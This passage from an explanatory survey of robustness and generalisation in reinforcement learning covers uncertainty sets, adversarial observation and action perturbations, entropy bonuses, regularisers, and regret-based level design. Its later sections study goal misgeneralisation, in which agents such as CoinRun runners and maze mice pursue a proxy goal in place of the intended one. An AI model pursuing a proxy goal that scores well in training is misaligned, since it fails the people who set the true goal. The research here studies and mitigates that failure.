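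In a second example, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient whose health may decline. Small model errors matter much more here. With τ = 0.09, the ordinary policy's reward falls from 100 in the nominal model to 31.51 in the worst case of the separate set. The robust policy for that set earns 89.56 in the nominal model and 38.69 in the worst case, so its break-even weight is 59 per cent. The robust policy for the linked set earns more in the nominal model, 92.92, but raises the worst-case reward only from 35.63 to 36.56. Its break-even weight is 88 per cent, so a less conservative set does not always give a better trade-off.

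### Choosing the size of the set

If the nominal model comes from data, the designer can include every model that the data do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. Blesch and Eisenhauer do this for the manager of a bus fleet, who decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine or just maintain it. The manager does not know how far each bus will travel. The uncertainty set contains the distributions whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies, in natural logarithms, is at most

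ρ = c / 2N

where N is the number of observations. The constant c comes from the chi-squared distribution and grows with the confidence level and the number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes, 55 observations and 95 per cent confidence, c is 5.99 and ρ is 0.054.

Very heavy use occurred in 1.2 per cent of the months in the data. The worst distribution in the 95 per cent set raises this to 2.5 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with about half as many observations. If the buses followed the worst distribution for 55 observations, the ordinary policy would do about 14 per cent worse than its user expected. But the 95 per cent policy does better than the ordinary one only if the true distribution is fairly far from the data, roughly as far as the worst case at 50 per cent confidence or further.

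Blesch and Eisenhauer then simulated the decisions for true distributions spread evenly over all the possibilities. A confidence level of 36 per cent gave the best worst-case performance, 10 per cent gave the smallest maximum regret, and zero, the ordinary policy, gave the best average performance. A very large set is not the best choice even for a manager who cares only about the worst case, because a very bad true distribution will usually show up in the data, and even the ordinary policy will then take it into account.

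This method allows only for errors due to limited data. ρ shrinks towards zero as N grows, and a simulator can generate unlimited data even if it matches the real robot poorly. To prepare for a change of environment, the designer has to decide what might change and by how much. If the uncertainty set for CoinRun covered different gravities and enemy speeds, the coin would still always be at the end of the level, so training would not discourage the agent from always running right.

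### Disturbed observations

Designers can rarely solve large problems exactly, so they approximate the worst case. EPOpt, which gave mixed results in the study by Packer and colleagues, trains on the sampled environments where the agent does worst. Another approach trains the agent to withstand an opponent that interferes with its observations or actions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an opponent that changes what the agent sees but not the environment. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, the true state is s, but the agent observes some other state from a set B(s), usually made up of states similar to s. For example, a car close to a wall may get a GPS reading that puts it in the middle of the road.

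Against such an opponent, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose a mouse should turn left in one room and right in another, and the opponent can make each room look like the other. A mouse that follows the ordinary optimal policy always turns the wrong way, while one that turns left or right with equal probability is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, because a higher value in one state can require a lower value in another.

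An opponent can do little harm to a policy that acts almost identically in similar states. According to Theorem 5 of the paper, the loss of return is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

where R is the size of the largest reward or penalty. D is the total variation distance, which is the most that a disturbance can change the probability of any group of actions. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × R × D. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below about half a per cent. Its main use is as a reason to keep D small.

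Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training objective. For each state in a batch of experience, the algorithm searches for the permitted observation that would most change the agent's choice of action, then penalises that change. The table compares agents trained with and without one version of the regulariser. Each cell shows the reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns one fixed action for each state.

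| Simulated robot | Algorithm | Ordinary training | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 / 884 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Walker | PPO | 4,620 / 914 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 / 142 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Walker | DDPG | 1,870 / 790 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 / 606 | 3,128 / 1,202 |

The regulariser raised the reward under attack in every case. It also clearly raised the ordinary reward for the humanoid with PPO and for the ant and the walker with DDPG. Zhang and colleagues note that these robots have relatively many state variables and that the humanoid is hard to train. The ordinary agents in these three cases were below the frontier, so both scores could improve. The ordinary reward fell slightly for the walker with PPO, but it rose to 4,912 with a different way of calculating the regulariser.

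A simpler method, attacking the agent during training, did badly. When attacks disturbed half of the humanoid's training steps, PPO's ordinary reward fell to 234 and its reward under attack fell to 98. Because both rewards fell, this is a training failure rather than a trade-off.

### Whether robustness has to cost anything

Disturbing an agent's actions during training gives clearer signs of a trade-off. In Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, the environment receives a blend of the agent's action a and an opponent's action ā:

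(1 − α)a + αā

With α = 0.2, the return in the normal environment fell markedly for two of the three simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, while with α = 0.01 it stayed about the same. When the experimenters changed the robots' mass, the stronger disturbance improved the results in most environments.

However, these results are relative to the return at normal mass, so part of the improvement may reflect a lower starting point. An agent that drops from 2,000 to 1,400 keeps 70 per cent of its return, while one that drops from 3,000 to 1,800 keeps 60 per cent but still scores higher. Liu and colleagues propose adjusting α during training, based on how far the opponent's action is from the agent's, and report better results than the standard algorithm when the environment changes.

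Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness to disturbed observations need not reduce ordinary performance. Their consistency assumption is that every observation an opponent can substitute for the true state has the same optimal action as the true state. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy against the strongest opponent. This policy still takes the optimal action when the opponent changes its observations, so it receives the same reward as it would without an opponent. No other policy can do better, because the opponent can always leave the observations unchanged.

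The assumption fails wherever a small error can change the right action. Li and colleagues prove that such states lie close to places where two actions tie for best or where values jump. They argue that in complicated tasks these states make up a tiny share of all states, around ε^d for errors of size ε in d dimensions. That estimate suits isolated ties. Where regions with different best actions meet, however, the ties normally form a whole boundary, and the share of states near it is proportional to ε, however large d is.

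For example, suppose a robot is in a 10-metre corridor with a charger at each end, and its position sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. Its best policy is to go to the nearer charger. The sensor error can make it choose the wrong charger only in the middle 20 centimetres, which is 2 per cent of the corridor. One wrong step there barely lengthens the trip, but an opponent who controls the error can cause a wrong step every time. If the robot takes short steps and the sensor always places it on the other side of the centre, it moves back and forth forever and never reaches a charger.

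A robot that always goes to the left-hand charger doesn't have this problem, but it travels 5 metres on average when 2.5 would be enough. A robot with memory can avoid nearly all of the extra distance by choosing a charger at the start and sticking to that choice.

The assumption is more plausible in the Atari games that Li and colleagues used, where the opponent could change each pixel by only 1/255 of the brightness range. Such a change rarely makes one game situation look like another that requires a different move. Yet ordinary DQN agents fail completely under these attacks.

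Li and colleagues attribute this to DQN learning its Q estimates by reducing the average error. The average can be small even when the error is large in many narrow regions, and the opponent needs only one such region near the current observation. They prove that in some environments there can be one near almost every state, however small the average error is. Their method, CAR-DQN, concentrates on the largest errors instead, including those at disturbed observations. Each cell below shows the score without an attack, followed by the score under one standard attack.

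| Game | Reducing the average error | Reducing the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

The ordinary score fell slightly in Freeway, stayed at the maximum in Pong and rose in the other two games. In these games, then, the agents' fragility came mainly from how they were trained. The experiments cover only tiny disturbances and agents that choose from a short list of actions.

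The dispute has continued. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) restates the consistency result in a more general form, while *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still treats the conflict between optimality and robustness as unresolved. The consistency result does not cover changes in how the environment responds to actions, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) studies.

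The findings on observations and actions are compatible, because changing a few pixels usually leaves the best action unchanged, while interfering with an agent's actions changes their consequences and so can change which action is best. In the delivery car example, driving fast first is best on every road in the set as long as the probability of ending up in the ditch stays below 40 per cent, so the car can be robust without giving up any return. Beyond 40 per cent, the best first move depends on the road, and a car that cannot tell which road it is on has to accept a lower return on one of them.

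## Regularisation: entropy, noise and limits on what the network can fit

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages an agent from fitting its training levels too closely. A designer can reward the agent for acting randomly, perturb its image observations, penalise large weights in its network, or slow down part of the learning. These methods need no uncertainty set or opponent, so they are easier to use than the worst-case methods, but they are less precise because the designer never specifies which changes the agent should withstand.

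Most of the game experiments test agents on new levels from the same generator, which are still in-distribution. The robot experiments with obstacles and moved targets do change the distribution.

### The entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, the agent maximises

J(π) = the expected sum, over all steps, of r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s))

Here H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy's action distribution in state s, computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

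If there is only one decision to make, the policy that maximises J picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(r/α). Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, worth 1 and 0.8. With α = 0.1, the robot is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to take the better route. The last column assumes that the robot earns nothing if it picks a blocked route.

| α | Chance of taking the better route | Expected reward | Expected reward with the better route blocked |
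|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.976 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.946 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.910 | 0.360 |

A robot that cannot see the blockage and has only one try faces a real trade-off. Each percentage point of probability that it moves to the second route lowers its average reward by 0.002 normally and raises it by 0.008 if the first route is blocked. Moving probability to the second route therefore helps on average if the chance of a blockage is above 20 per cent, but always taking that route would then be better still. Randomness is more useful if either route might be blocked and the robot does not know which. With α = 1 it then earns at least 0.36 on average, while a robot with a fixed route may earn nothing.

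Randomness also helps an agent that can keep trying, as in the shirt-and-coat example. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows that training with an entropy bonus produces that example's square-root rule if the reward for each option is half the logarithm of its probability of being right. Ordinary rewards don't contain these probabilities, which is one reason why randomness that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty can fail.

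### What the robustness theorems guarantee

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) worked out which changes an entropy bonus protects against, with the bonus's weight α set to 1.

Theorem 4.1 is about changes in the reward. An opponent may replace r with any other reward function r̃ for which

the expected sum, over all steps, of log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) − r̃(s, a)) ≤ ε

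where Σₐ adds up over the possible actions. The exponential makes one large cut in reward much more expensive for the opponent than several small ones. According to the theorem, the lowest return the opponent can inflict on a policy is J(π), up to a constant that is the same for every policy. Maximising J is therefore the same as preparing for this opponent. The opponent's best reply is to make the agent's favourite actions less rewarding relative to the others, so a predictable agent loses the most.

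The guarantee can be loose. In the two-route example, a set of rewards just large enough to include a blocked better route guarantees the robot 0.01 with α = 0.1, 0.06 with α = 0.2 and 0.28 with α = 1. The robot earns more than this in each case, as the table shows.

Theorem 4.2 is about changes in how the environment responds. Let p be the transition probabilities in training and p̃ the opponent's. The opponent may choose any p̃ for which

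the expected sum, over all steps, of log ∬ p(s′|s, a) / p̃(s′|s, a) da ds′ ≤ ε

The opponent uses up this budget by making outcomes rare that were common in training. If J(π; p, r) is the entropy objective for dynamics p and reward r, and an episode has T steps, then for every allowed p̃

J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T × exp(J(π; p, r̄))

where r̄(s, a, s′) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

To get the guarantee for the reward r, which must be positive, the designer has to train the agent on the pessimistic reward r̄ instead. Taking the logarithm of r makes r̄ pessimistic, because low rewards reduce the logarithm more than high ones raise it. A reward that alternates between 4 and 0.25 averages 2.1, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a steady reward of 1. The second term of r̄ is higher in places where the outcome is already random, which an opponent should find harder to exploit. This term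 is constant if the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Otherwise the designer needs a good model of the environment to calculate it.

Lemma 4.3 gives the size of the opponent's budget when the actions are discrete:

ε = T × the expected value of [H(s′|s, a) under p̃ + H(π(·|s))] ≥ T × the expected value of H(π(·|s))

A policy with an average entropy of 0.5 over 100 steps is therefore covered for a budget of at least 50. For a nearly deterministic policy, this lower limit is close to zero. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that only relatively large entropy coefficients produce robustness. A larger budget is not always better, because the policy with the most entropy ignores the reward. They leave open whether the guarantee extends to the KL divergence sets that other work on robustness uses.

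### Obstacles and moved targets

In their main illustration, two simulated robot arms learned to push a puck to a goal across an empty table. Both used the same code, but one was trained with an entropy bonus weighted at α = 0.01 and the other at α = 0.00001. The experimenters then put a barrier of three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, roughly halfway between the puck and the goal, and ran 100 episodes. The arm trained with almost no entropy bonus always used the same route and nearly always hit the barrier. The other arm had learned many routes and often got round the barrier.

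In a second test, they knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps. All the arms did well without a knock, whatever their entropy coefficient, but only the arm with the largest coefficient coped with the harder knocks. The extra entropy therefore barely reduced performance in training. This makes sense if many routes are almost equally good. If the second route in the earlier example gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.8, an α of 0.1 would lower the expected reward by only 0.005, and the expected reward with the better route blocked would rise to 0.47.

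The results were similar when a robot had to put a peg in a hole and the experimenters searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. With small shifts, agents trained with and without the bonus both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus did, and at larger shifts neither did.

An entropy bonus is also better than adding the same noise everywhere. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, an agent trained with the bonus moved precisely at first and more randomly later, where mistakes mattered less. Adding uniform noise to an agent trained without the bonus also helped it get round a new obstacle, but sent it into the penalised areas.

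Increasing entropy can reduce robustness as well as improve it. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents that control two chaotic systems from noisy observations. In both systems, raising the entropy coefficient to an intermediate value made the agents more robust to the noise. Beyond that value, robustness kept improving in one system and got worse in the other.

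### When the bonus rewards the wrong thing

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe tasks in which the entropy bonus ruins training. In their simplest example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, earning 1 if the new number is within 0.1 of zero and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it picks.

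The best plan is to go to the good state and pick a number near zero. But the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the interval's width, and the safe interval in the good state is only 0.2 wide. With α = 1 and no discounting, the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.6, while the bad state is worth about −1 + log 2 = −0.3. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, because it can act more randomly there. It prefers the good state only if α is below about 0.87. SAC, which uses an entropy bonus, did learn to go to the bad state, while PPO learned the right policy.

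Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states like these to any task with continuous actions can make the entropy objective favour any behaviour at a chosen point, without changing the truly best policy. More training does not help, because the agent is already maximising its objective.

The same problem appeared in a more realistic task, flying a simulated quadrotor along a path. SAC learned the task with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. Many control tasks have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. In such tasks, an entropy bonus can lower the training score without improving robustness.

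### Limits on the network

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun and used it to test regularisers that were already standard in supervised learning:

- Weight decay, or ℓ2 regularisation, penalises large weights.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.
- Data augmentation alters the pictures, in this case by covering random rectangles with random colours.
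- Batch normalisation rescales the signals in each layer using the averages of the current batch of examples, which makes them slightly noisy.

Without these regularisers, an agent trained on 500 levels solved 99.2 per cent of them but only 80.3 per cent of new ones. Each of the four regularisers improved generalisation, and combining weight decay, augmentation and batch normalisation did slightly better than any one of them alone. Increasing the entropy bonus and replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones each helped more than any of the four. The clearest drawback was that agents trained with dropout or extra randomness learned more slowly, so they were given 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

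A simpler network does not necessarily generalise better. Cobbe and colleagues also compared a shallow network with a deeper one. Each cell shows the percentage of training levels solved, then the percentage of new levels solved.

| Training levels | Shallow network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |

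With 100 training levels, both networks memorised the levels and did equally badly on new ones. With more levels, the deeper network scored higher on both training and new levels. Generalising well did not require the shallow network's lower training score with 4,000 levels, since the deeper network generalised better and kept most of its training score.

Later regularisers had mixed results. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compared several of them on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game. The scores are percentages of PPO's score, averaged over the games.

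| Method | What it does | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Passes pictures through a random network layer | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limits the information that reaches the policy (an information bottleneck) and adds noise selectively | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Trains on blends of pictures | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | Chooses data augmentations automatically | 118.9 | 139.7 |

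Rand-FM lowered the scores on both training levels and new levels, and the information bottleneck made no clear difference, given a standard deviation of more than 8 points across runs. Mixreg and UCB-DrAC raised both scores, as the strongest weight penalty did in the Taxi and Cliff Walking experiments. None of the four methods raised the score on new levels while lowering the training score. Plain PPO was below the trade-off frontier, so the better regularisers could improve both scores.

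### Why a good value estimate can make a worse policy

Raileanu and Fergus traced part of PPO's overfitting to the return estimates its critic learns. They compared two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that open with almost the same scene. In both, the agent should go right, and it earns 10 points at the goal. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening scene is worth 9.76 in the first level and 9.51 in the second.

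The agent cannot see how long a level is, so the critic can get both predictions right only by recognising the level. For example, it can learn that a black background means a short level and a blue one means a long level. The policy doesn't need the background, but it usually shares most of its network with the critic, so the features the critic needs to recognise levels also affect which action the agent chooses.

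Giving the policy and the critic separate networks does not work on its own, because the policy's learning signal is too sparse and noisy to teach it to interpret images. DAAC solves this by also training the policy network to predict advantages, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than the critic's value estimates do. IDAAC adds a penalty when a second network can predict from the policy's features which of two scenes came first.

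As percentages of PPO's scores again, DAAC scored 131.0 on the training levels and 162.3 on new ones, and IDAAC scored 132.2 and 163.7. Both methods beat PPO on both sets of levels, and nearly all of the gain came from DAAC's changes. PPG, which also separates the networks but still teaches the policy network to predict values, scored 144.5 and 152.2. There does seem to be a trade-off between PPG and IDAAC, since IDAAC scored about 12 points lower on the training levels and about 12 points higher on new ones, with standard deviations of about 6.

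Raileanu and Fergus also report that PPO agents trained on more levels have less accurate critics and generalise better. This is weak evidence that an accurate critic harms generalisation, because training on more levels would cause both. A better test is a variant of DAAC whose policy network predicts values instead of advantages. It scored lower than DAAC on both training and new levels in the four games they tried. DAAC's own critic still memorises the length of levels, but this doesn't hurt the policy, because the critic is in a separate network.

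### Why critics memorise

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) explains why value learning tends towards memorisation even within a single level. Most critics use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo learning instead moves the estimate towards the return the agent actually collected from that state onwards.

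Suppose a robot shuttles between rooms A and B and earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts in A. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 50.25 and B is worth 49.75. These values consist of a shared level of 50 and a difference of 0.5. Temporal-difference learning learns the difference quickly, because it comes directly from the reward. It learns the shared level slowly, because each room's estimate depends on the other's, and both start out too low.

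Observation 4.1 of the paper makes this exact for a critic that stores a separate value for every state. It splits the value function into patterns, each with a number λ. Moving one step ahead multiplies a pattern by λ on average, so λ is close to 1 for smooth patterns and negative for jagged ones. After a training time t, the remaining error in a pattern is its initial error multiplied by

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

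For the robot, λ is 1 for the shared level and −1 for the difference, so the exponents are −0.01t and −1.99t. The critic therefore learns the difference 199 times as fast as the shared level. With Monte Carlo learning, it would learn both at the same speed.

A neural network could most easily extend the smooth patterns to states it has not seen, but these patterns appear last. Early in training, the network has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this leads it to treat each state separately. They tested this by updating a network on one state at a time and measuring how much its estimates for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the critics became more like lookup tables as training went on and generalised between states less than untrained networks did. This did not happen without rewards. In Procgen, a critic with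 its own network behaved more like a lookup table than the policies did, at least early in training.

Treating states separately can also keep training stable. Temporal-difference learning uses the network's own estimates as targets, so an update that spreads to other states can shift those targets and destabilise training. Forcing a critic to generalise more from the start may therefore stop it from learning.

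### Slower critics

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, regularised the critic directly. They started from PPG and tried two ways to keep its value estimates low. One reduces the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, so that a reward 500 steps away counts for 8 per cent of its value instead of 61 per cent. The other penalises large estimates. Both raised the average score on training levels and new ones, so PPG was not on the trade-off frontier. Later in training, however, the estimates levelled off too early, which limited further progress.

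Their own method, DCPG, updates the critic less often than the policy but with more data each time. The critic's estimates lag behind the improving policy at first and catch up later. DCPG also raised both scores, even though its policy and critic share one network. Sharing a network is therefore harmful only if the critic learns in a way that encourages memorisation.

### Learning from a copy

A designer can also let the critic memorise and then discard the network. Lyle and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy a finished PPO agent, so that the copy never had to fit the jagged early value estimates. The copies scored clearly better than the originals on new levels in five Procgen games, including BigFish and BossFight. In a separate test on four Atari games, networks that copied the actions of a DQN agent matched or nearly matched its score in three and were less sensitive to noise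 in the picture. Later work by Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues on ensembles of copied policies builds on this advantage of copying.

In *Representation Convergence* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues have two agents copy each other while they are still learning. Each agent plays its own episodes and trains with PPO, plus a penalty for its KL divergence from the other agent. The table shows the scores on new levels of three Procgen games, after training on 500 levels, for different penalty weights.

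| Weight | BigFish | Chaser | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain PPO) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 |

A moderate penalty worked best. The agents trained for 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual number, and plain PPO had achieved almost nothing on new levels of BigFish by then, so part of the gain may come from faster learning. But in FruitBot, when Xie and colleagues doubled PPO's network size, batch size and experience, PPO nearly matched the training score of the agents that copied each other and still did much worse on new levels. Mutual copying did not lower the training score in that game. With a different base algorithm, mutual copying helped in three of four games. In the fourth, FruitBot, the score fell from 2.3 to 1.1, but this difference was within the variation between runs.

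The paper also proves a lower bound on performance across all the visual styles a game might have. The bound improves as the policy becomes less sensitive to style, but it subtracts a term equal to 2(1 − Z) times the highest possible return, where Z is the share of styles that training covers. If training covers less than half of the styles, this term exceeds the highest possible return.

Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with an example of two agents that collect coins. In agent A's training data, the coin is on the right whenever the background is red and on the left whenever it is cyan, so A may learn to follow the colour. Agent B has seen the coin on both sides with each background. Following the colour would often fail for B, so the pressure to agree pushes A towards looking for the coin.

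This correction works because B's experience differs from A's in a relevant way. Two agents trained on the CoinRun levels from the goal misgeneralisation experiment could both learn to run to the right, and the penalty would be zero.

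## Choosing the training environments

If the coin is at the end of every CoinRun level, no regulariser can teach the agent to pursue the coin itself, so the designer has to change the levels. Langosco and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising the coin's position in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents much less likely to run past it, and larger percentages helped further.

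A little variety in the training environments is not always enough. In a maze game from the same study, the goal was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agents learned to go to the corner. The experimenters then placed the goal at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on the goal's location until the region was quite large.

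### Domain randomisation and rare levels

Domain randomisation is the standard way to vary the training environments. The designer lists the features that may change, such as friction or the positions of walls, and the simulator draws new values for each episode from a fixed distribution. The agent learns to maximise its average return over these draws. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that maximising the average does not guarantee good performance in any particular difficult configuration. Random draws may also rarely produce the configurations that matter. For example, blocks scattered over a grid seldom line up into the walls of a maze.

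*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grid levels with a key and a locked door placed at random. In most levels, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The door blocks the only path to the goal in just a few levels, and the agent can learn what the key is for only from these. Because these levels are rare, they have little effect on the average return.

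### A proxy goal that costs almost nothing in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about proxy goals. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner", because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing, since a mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

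In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1. According to Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy with these two properties:

- Its training score is within ε of the best possible.
- In deployment it pursues the proxy goal optimally, and its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

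The proof constructs such a policy by having it follow the proxy goal everywhere. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in a distinguishing level, so its training score falls by at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the training levels and 90 per cent of the deployment levels are distinguishing, with C = 0.8. The proxy-following mouse loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, we cannot use the score to rule out this mouse's policy. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

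### Minimising the worst regret

The same mouse has a regret of more than 0.8 in the distinguishing levels. An adversary, meaning an algorithm that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, would therefore choose those levels for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using the policy with the lowest value of

the maximum of G(π; θ) over all levels θ

where G(π; θ) is the policy's regret in level θ.

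According to Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for every distribution over the levels available to the adversary. The proof is short if the policy can see the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. With ε = 0.01, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in deployment instead of more than 0.72.

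Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best possible return for every distribution has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. If the regret on the adversary's levels is up to η below the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

Worst-case return, the objective of robust Markov decision processes, works badly when some levels have no solution. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns 0, so worst-case return cannot rank the policies. Regret in that maze is also 0 for every policy, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low returns, for most training distributions about 80 per cent of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of random mazes with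 the cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

Dennis and colleagues proved a related result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose the total reward is between 0.8 and 1 for success and between 0 and 0.1 for failure. A policy that fails in an environment where success is possible has a regret of at least 0.7 there, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 0.2. Minimising the worst regret will therefore select a policy that succeeds wherever possible, if one exists.

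### Replaying and editing levels

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, trains a level generator together with two agents. The generator earns reward when the second agent does better than the first, so it gains nothing from making impossible levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, the generator often made simple tracks that suited the second agent.

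Jiang and colleagues' alternative, robust prioritised level replay, generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones in a store called a buffer. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the buffer holds 4,096 levels, and each round of training takes one of two forms:

1. In about two thirds of the rounds, the algorithm draws new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them without learning from them. The algorithm estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates, discarding others from the buffer to make room.
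2. In the remaining rounds, the algorithm draws levels from the buffer. The agent plays them and learns from them with PPO, and the algorithm updates their regret estimates.

Jiang and colleagues proved that learning from new, random levels can lead the agent away from the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. If a share q of the learning comes from these levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2q, so the bound guarantees nothing at q = 0.5. Their robust version sets q to zero, which seems wasteful, but it did better than the original on mazes and Formula 1 tracks designed by people.

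The algorithm does not simply replay the level with the highest estimate. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying a level as

(1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_age

P_score is larger for levels with higher estimated regret, and P_age is proportional to the time since the algorithm last updated the estimate. The algorithm includes P_age because an agent that has improved may no longer have much regret in a level it last played long ago. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1.

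ACCEL adds a third kind of round. After each replay, it copies the replayed levels and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the copies and keeps those with the highest estimated regret, so one useful level can become many similar ones.

Both methods need a regret estimate. The max-latest estimator subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The oracle-latest estimator replaces the highest return achieved with the best possible return, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated by solving each maze exactly. The best possible return can rarely be calculated for real tasks, so the oracle's role is to show what a better estimator could achieve.

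### Three mazes

The experiments used three environments on a 13 by 13 grid. The mouse could see the whole maze. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed for the mouse to pursue the true goal under domain randomisation.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Common training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
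| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. A mouse that values keys for their own sake does well when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful it wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

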